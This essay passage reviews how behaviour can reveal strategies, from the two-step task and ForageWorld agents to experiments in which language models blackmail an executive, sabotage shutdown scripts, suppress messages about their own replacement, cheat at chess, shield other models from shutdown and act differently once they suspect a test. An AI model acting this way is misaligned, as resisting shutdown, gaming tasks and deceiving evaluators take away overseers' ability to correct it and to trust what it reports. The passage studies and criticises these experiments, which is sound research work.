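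Misunderstanding may not explain everything. In *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, Luna del Valle, Vadillo and Luque (2023) repeated the magic-carpet experiment with a larger sample. The better instructions again increased planning, but winning still made people more likely to repeat their choice. This effect was stronger when each option always appeared on the same side of the screen, so players could link it to one hand movement. Leaving out people who had failed questions about the task made little difference.

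Most people probably plan when they understand the task, and some probably also form simple associations when its layout makes this easy. Either way, a low w alone is poor evidence of habit. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, note that researchers have used the hybrid model to study obsessive-compulsive disorder and gambling disorder. A patient who misunderstood the instructions could look like one with unusually strong habits.

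### Recovery tests, simulations and attempts to rule a model out

Recovery tests, like the one with simulated worms, can check either a model's estimates or the choice between models. To check the estimates (*parameter recovery*), researchers can simulate players with known values of w, fit the model to their choices, and compare its estimates with the known values. The simulated players should make as many choices as the real ones, because an estimate that is accurate after 10,000 trials may be useless after 200. In the replication with 206 people, the middle half of the estimates of w ran from 0 to 0.66. A recovery test can indicate how much of that range is likely to be noise.

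A *model recovery* test checks whether model fitting identifies the strategy that generated the choices. Akam and colleagues simulated five strategies, including planning, the fixed rule and the latent-state strategy, and fitted all five models to each set of choices. The true model always fitted best. The margin was smallest for data from the fixed rule, which the latent-state model fitted almost as well.

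But a method could pass such a test on model-free learners, planners and mixtures of the two, and still mislabel a planner that learns slowly after rare transitions.

Researchers therefore also simulate behaviour from the fitted model and compare it with the real behaviour. A model can fit much better than its rival and still fail this comparison. Suppose a player in the original task makes 200 choices after 140 usual transitions and 60 rare ones, half of each with a win. An analyst compares two models. One repeats the last first-stage choice with a fixed probability, whatever happened. The other has one probability of repeating after a win and another after no win. Their best fits are:

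| Transition and result | Player repeated | Fixed model | Win-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, win | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Usual, no win | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Rare, win | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Rare, no win | 60% | 50% | 25% |

The win-based model makes the player's choices more than 200 billion times as probable as the fixed model does, mainly because usual transitions are more common. But it fails on the trials that the task was designed around, which are wins after rare transitions. In a simulation, the model repeats its choice after 75 per cent of these wins, while the player did so after only 40 per cent and usually switched. An analyst who compared only how well the two models fit would wrongly conclude that the player just repeats rewarded choices.

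Feher da Silva and Hare found a similar problem with real players. When they simulated the best-fitting hybrid model, its choices depended on the previous four trials in a substantially different way from the players' choices. Gijsen and colleagues reanalysed four data sets, simulating each person's fitted model 20 times. For the people who had heard the stories, the hybrid model failed to reproduce how strongly the effect of winning depended on the transition. An alternative model, in which players also value information, fitted two of the data sets better, but it did not fully reproduce the players' exploration either.

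The most informative comparisons involve behaviour that a model could not produce with any settings. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, no ordinary model-free learner showed the planner's pattern once the analysis included whether the first choice was right, so finding that pattern in an animal would count against all of those learners. Evidence that trials further back influence choices would count against the fixed rule, and quick adjustment to reversed links would count against a simple latent-state strategy. Ruling out these alternatives strengthens the evidence for planning, but a high likelihood alone cannot rule them out.

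### ForageWorld: a planner by behaviour but not by design

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, argue against inferring an AI agent's strategy from its design, even though researchers usually know which learning method they used. The team trained agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. Cows become scarce where the agent has been eating, so it has to move on and come back later. The layout changes with each episode.

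The reward depends on the agent's health, food, water and energy. The agent earns 0.5 per step when all four are above half their maximum, and 0.3 when one has fallen below that level. Its network has 512 memory units that carry information from one step to the next. The researchers trained it with a standard model-free method for 3 billion steps, and gave it no component for simulating the results of its actions.

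The trained agents first explored a new landscape in widening loops around their starting point, then travelled fairly directly between places where they had found food. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare this change from exploring to revisiting with the behaviour of the mice studied by Rosenberg and colleagues. The resemblance is weak evidence of planning, because a simulated walker with four turning probabilities reproduced much of how those mice explored.

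The researchers next looked at which food patches the agents returned to. They fitted a statistical model to 7,978 cases from five agents, each recording whether the agent had chosen a particular patch. Agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows, and slightly avoided those where they had met predators. These effects were statistically clear, but the model predicted the choices poorly, so much of what determined them is still unexplained. Its reported likelihood implies that it gave what actually happened an average probability of about 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

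The main evidence for planning is that a simple decoder could estimate the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from the network's current activity, and did so better than a baseline built from the agent's average movement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning. But the agent's future position would also be predictable without planning if it tended to keep walking in the same direction or to follow regular loops. A tougher baseline would predict the future position from the agent's current position and recent movements, much as the model of the crawling worms allowed for drift.

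The decoding also depended on training the agents to report their position relative to where they started, in addition to earning reward. Without this extra objective, decoding fell to chance and the agents did worse in large landscapes, but their patterns of movement hardly changed. The planning-like movement therefore did not require the decoded information. The researchers also did not alter the network's activity to see whether the agent would change course.

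In a later account of the work, also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that it is hard to tell implicit planning from a simple rule of thumb from behaviour alone. An agent walking towards food could be following a planned route or deciding at each step from memory.

The evidence that these agents plan is thus suggestive at best, but their design does not rule out planning. "Model-free" describes how training adjusted the network, and a network with memory can learn to use that memory in ways its designers never specified. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' simulated brain is a similar example for mice. One part of it learned values and actions from prediction errors, but another part supplied that part with an estimate of the task's hidden state. Developers can tell from the training method which strategies they built in, but they need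 other evidence to find out which ones the agent learned.

Changing the links between actions and results would be a better test, as it was in the rodent task. Researchers could let a ForageWorld agent discover that a passage has closed, then place it at a food patch where the shortest route to water used to go through that passage. An agent that plans its route should take a different one from the start, while an agent that follows stored responses should head for the closed passage first.

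## Language models that break rules: experiments on what drives the behaviour

A language model that blackmails someone poses the same problem as a rat in the two-step task, because different processes could lead to the same choice. In 2025, two sets of experiments led many people to attribute self-preservation to language models. In both, models broke rules without being told to, and researchers disagreed about what the models were pursuing.

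### Blackmail and shutdown

In a study that Anthropic published, Lynch and colleagues gave models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that in a more extreme scenario, which combined the threat of replacement with a conflict over goals, most models took actions that led to the executive's death.

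The researchers also tried a version in which the model had no explicit goal and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Their written reasoning only partly supported self-preservation, the motive that this version seems to leave. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it, or that the replacement might not really have the same priorities. Lynch and colleagues suspected a combination of causes.

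Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of Palisade Research, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts this as some evidence of shutdown resistance, but points out that it comes from a single task and that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

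### Making the instructions clearer

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, built a similar task to find out why models resisted. The model had to collect all the problems before it could submit its answers, so a shutdown halfway through would prevent it from finishing. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions, and counted it as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem:

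| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told that a shutdown message might appear and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the maths was finished | 100% |

The first figure overstates the resistance, because a model that stopped to save its work also counted as not complying. o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, complied in all 500 runs in each of the last three conditions.

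The last condition is particularly informative because a model whose goal was to keep running would have as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing the maths as before, while a model whose goal was to finish the maths would not. Gemini's written reasoning suggests a third possibility, that it was unsure whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Without advance warning, this doubt appeared in a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply. With the warning, Gemini failed less often, but the doubt appeared in 89 per cent of the failures. A person in an escape room might likewise treat an announcement that the game is about to end as another puzzle.

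Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, which a clear order could have overridden.

A member of the Palisade team replied that the two groups mostly agreed. Palisade had never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and it also thought the models resisted shutdown mainly to complete the task. But when Palisade told models that the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, some still resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed that Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than their own.

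Another of Palisade's results is hard to explain by unclear priorities alone. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), models resisted shutdown more when the researchers moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Developers usually train models to give the system prompt more weight than users' messages, so one would expect the move to reduce resistance.

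The explanation both sides share is only partly reassuring. Almost any task is harder to finish after a shutdown, so a model that cares only about its current task could resist shutdown in many situations. The source of the goal still matters for prevention, because developers may be able to limit a goal that comes from the instructions by writing better ones. That would be harder with a goal that the model brought to every conversation.

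### What went wrong with the ape-language studies

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Most of the ape research relied on researchers who were close to their animals and noted down the most impressive things the animals did. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Observers took this as a name she had invented, but she could have been signing "water" for the water and "bird" for the bird.

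The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first hoped that his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and counted Nim's signs for statistical analysis. After watching many hours of video, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans had similarly seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer's breathing.

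Terrace also considered a simpler explanation for the signing, that chimpanzees might have learned only that signing rapidly for a treat got it sooner. Nim once made 16 signs in a row, asking for an orange over and over without any grammar. An ape that wanted to converse and an ape that wanted an orange would both sign a lot around people holding oranges, and earlier researchers had not tried to distinguish the two goals. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

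Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in AI research, such as relying on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind to trick a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise studies whose comparisons cannot support their conclusions. In one experiment on whether models hide their abilities, the researchers instructed the model to answer dangerous questions wrongly. It did so, but a model that simply follows instructions would be expected to do the same. Another study reported that models cheat at chess, but it counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, and some of these could have been ordinary bad moves. However, o3 did try to rewrite the position on the board in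 74 per cent of games.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the shutdown experiments may seem alarming because of the story surrounding the model's behaviour. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it sometimes recommends one and sometimes the other, nobody concludes that it has a dangerous drive. They argue that a model that wavers between finishing its maths and shutting down may be doing the same thing. On the blackmail scenario, they note that Lynch and colleagues acknowledged closing off other ways for the model to reach its goal and putting it under strong pressure.

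Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing" because these words imply beliefs and desires that the experiments have not established. They compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is little evidence of what the actor wants.

Researchers still sometimes read human motives into such behaviour. In a University of California study described by Fortune (2026), models acted to protect other AI models from shutdown. The researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity", while Fortune mentions that the models could be imitating human protectiveness in their training data. A useful control would test whether models also protect things that are not agents, such as a colleague's database. If they did, the behaviour might have little to do with solidarity.

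### Where the comparison is weak

Terrace had to film Nim's sessions to discover what the trainers were doing. In most experiments on language models, the complete prompt is recorded, so other researchers can look for a misleading cue, remove it and run the same model again, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did with the unclear instructions.

Prompting also matters less for some claims about AI than it did for claims about apes. If Nim signed only when his trainers prompted him, he had not learned to use language. But a model that blackmails people only when emails put it under pressure can still do harm, because real emails may put it under similar pressure. The comparison with an actor is limited for the same reason, since a model with access to an email account can send a real threat while playing a role.

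The dessert example is convincing about motives, since wavering between two instructions does not require a wish to survive. It is less convincing about risk, because people can accept an assistant that sometimes recommends the wrong dessert, but they need a shutdown command to work every time.

Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously. Their criticism is stronger against claims about why models misbehave than against claims that models can misbehave.

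### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) report a study that answers several of these criticisms. Like Summerfield and colleagues, they work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They published their research questions and planned analysis before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick out the most striking result afterwards. They ran 23 language models from four companies in 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 samples.

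The researchers studied *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning actions a model takes on its own that break norms or go against what people intend. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it suggests that the model acts from different values, and many of their cases had other possible explanations. In one scenario, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the model can fail to send it. Another AI model judged whether the behaviour had occurred, using a specific description of what to look for.

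Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of these scenarios, which they call factors:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding misbehaviour |
| Whether its goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
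| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Label for the reasoning section |

The strategic factors are those that should matter to an agent that breaks rules to achieve something. Such an agent should misbehave more when it has something to gain and less when it would be caught or fail. Which factors count as strategic is partly a matter of judgement, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge.

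They argue that changes in behaviour reveal more about motives than the overall rate does. Suppose a model often suppresses the message about discontinuing it. It may be trying to preserve itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that it could lead a model to do almost anything. Self-preservation becomes a more plausible explanation if the model suppresses the message less often when the message no longer threatens it, and a poor one if the rate stays the same.

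The computer set each factor at random, independently of the others, so threats appeared about equally often with and without human review. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each factor separately. They could not fit every factor into every scenario. For example, the spam-filter scenario had no threat to the model.

### Measuring the effect of a factor

Järviniemi and colleagues measured effects as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, to 2 to 19, so the model misbehaves in 2 runs out of 21, or about 9.5 per cent. The same odds ratio would raise a rate of 50 per cent to about 67 per cent.

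Odds ratios are useful when behaviour is rare. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 50 to 54 per cent are both four percentage points, but the odds ratio is about 5 for the first and about 1.2 for the second.

To estimate the ratios, the researchers used logistic regression, which adds up the effects of the factors:

log(odds of unsanctioned behaviour) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The baseline b can differ for each model and scenario. F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the 12 factors, and each c is the fitted effect of a setting. A setting that doubles the odds adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds.

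This equation has the same form as the soft-optimal policy, in which the log odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference in their values. Each c could therefore be the amount a factor adds to the value of breaking the rule, or it could only reflect how the model reacts to certain phrases. The equation would fit equally well in both cases, so a large c does not show that the model has a goal.

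### Circular analysis

The first versions of the scenarios usually produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers had to modify them until some appeared. They think this practice is common in the field and can lead to *circular analysis*, in which the search for a behaviour also creates the evidence about its cause.

For example, suppose threats have no general effect on a model, and any wording of a scenario has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering misbehaviour, whether or not it includes a threat. A researcher keeps rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then deletes the threat. If the result is in effect a new wording, it has the same 1 in 20 chance, so in 19 cases out of 20 the misbehaviour would disappear and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the threat had caused it.

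It therefore matters how long researchers searched before they found a behaviour, as the Palisade team member pointed out in the reply to Rajamanoharan and Nanda. Palisade had found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt, but readers could not have known that.

Järviniemi and colleagues still had to search for scenarios that produced misbehaviour, and they modified some scenarios around a dozen times. But they tested each modification on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models, and kept those that raised the average rate of misbehaviour. This gave them less opportunity to tailor a scenario to threats or to one model.

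This protection was incomplete because some settings came up more often than others. A goal conflict appeared in 75 per cent of samples and a stated goal in 89 per cent. Changes that worked well with those settings were therefore more likely to survive, which could exaggerate their effects. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge the bias but do not consider it a major limitation. They also warn that scenarios designed to produce misbehaviour may not resemble ordinary use.

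### What changed the models' behaviour

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained the behaviour about equally well. The researchers measured how much each group improved the regression's predictions, averaging over the two orders in which the groups can be added. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 if included first and 50 (100 minus 50) if included second. The average is 55 of the 100 units, a share of 55 per cent. In the real data, the strategic share was slightly over half, and between 30 and 70 per cent for most of the 17 models with enough data.

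This is evidence that strategic considerations influence the models, but the share has little meaning outside the study because it depends on which factors the researchers chose and how forcefully they wrote them. It also covers only the variation that the 12 factors explain. When the researchers ran some scenarios repeatedly, they found that these factors often missed much of the predictable variation, some of which came from details specific to individual scenarios.

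The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions about misbehaviour and instructions about acting independently. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92 per cent of cases. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. The study therefore gives more support to the idea that models pursue the goals in their instructions than to the idea that they have a general survival drive.

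Whether the unsanctioned action would work had little effect on the models' behaviour. Of the factors tested, this one is closest to the tests in which researchers devalued a rat's food or moved a coin. An agent that hides a message to prevent a decision should have less reason to hide it if the recipient is about to hear the news in a meeting anyway. The small effect counts against the idea that models choose these actions mainly for their results. However, the scenarios often mentioned such details only briefly and discussed threats and conflicts at length, so the models may have missed the details, just as a rat that has not yet tasted the spoiled food does not know that it has changed.

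The share of strategic factors showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues found some evidence that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of it came from the scenario about buying computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the user's email unless there was a goal conflict, in which case they often asked the user for clarification first. Asking first counts as unsanctioned because the email was urgent, but a cautious human assistant might do the same.

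The researchers repeated the analysis without this scenario and three others in which the behaviour could be interpreted innocently. The effects of stated goals and goal conflicts became much smaller in the more capable half of the models, and strategic factors explained less of those models' behaviour. The finding of growing sensitivity to goal conflict is therefore tentative, and that sensitivity may reflect caution.

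Data on the more capable models were also sparse. Claude Opus 4.5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in nine of the 11 scenarios. GPT-5 showed such behaviour in only one scenario, where the model had to point out another system's mistake while writing a summary. A model could fail that test because it did not notice the mistake. Pooling hundreds of thousands of samples cannot make up for having only one or two informative scenarios for a model.

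### When the instructions supply the goal

Researchers who withhold water from mice also create the goal they later find. But thirst is part of a mouse's biology, and a thirsty mouse will look for water in any maze. An instruction to complete a maths task applies to one conversation, and a model that resists shutdown to obey it may not resist without that instruction.

A test for a lasting goal should include runs without any assigned goal. Lynch and colleagues included such runs, and most models still resorted to blackmail, so following instructions does not fully explain their results. The results also do not establish that the models were trying to preserve themselves, because a story about an assistant under threat may suggest a role to play even if nobody states a goal. Repeating the scenario with a threat to something else the assistant could protect, such as a colleague's job, would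 help distinguish these explanations.

Audits of planted goals partly avoid this problem because the goal comes from training and persists when the prompt changes. In an ordinary model, researchers have to look for a preference that persists across many unrelated instructions.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a mouse, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 suspected or believed that the situation was artificial in 30 per cent of the transcripts they checked, compared with about 6 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4. Changing the factors also changed how often the Claude 4.5 models raised this suspicion, with a goal conflict, for example, making it somewhat more likely. A factor meant to affect a model's motives can therefore also affect its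 belief that the situation is real, and the regression cannot separate the two effects. The researchers had too little evidence to say how suspicion affected misbehaviour.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models' scores correspond to picking out the test from a pair, one of each kind, between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest. However, classifying a finished transcript is different from noticing a test while taking it. Summerfield and colleagues made this objection to an earlier study of the same kind, comparing the models to a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without any information about where its own computer is.

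Recognising a test does not always change behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal signs of test recognition changed its behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study in which adding or removing statements about being in a test had little effect on the answers of several reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research which found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

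A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it recognises that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well because they thought they were being watched. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its performance, while telling it a false purpose for the test worsened it.

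A small experiment on a newer model found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, an almost sevenfold drop in the odds. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This result is tentative and comes from one task. It may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

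*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for earlier models. Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, so nobody outside the company can correct the audit results for the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

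One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details from these conversations and has a new model continue them from a fixed point. This should give a better estimate of how often the model will misbehave after release. It is less useful for finding out why it misbehaves, because to test a motive, researchers must add a threat, change a goal or alter the outcome, and each change may make the conversation look less real.
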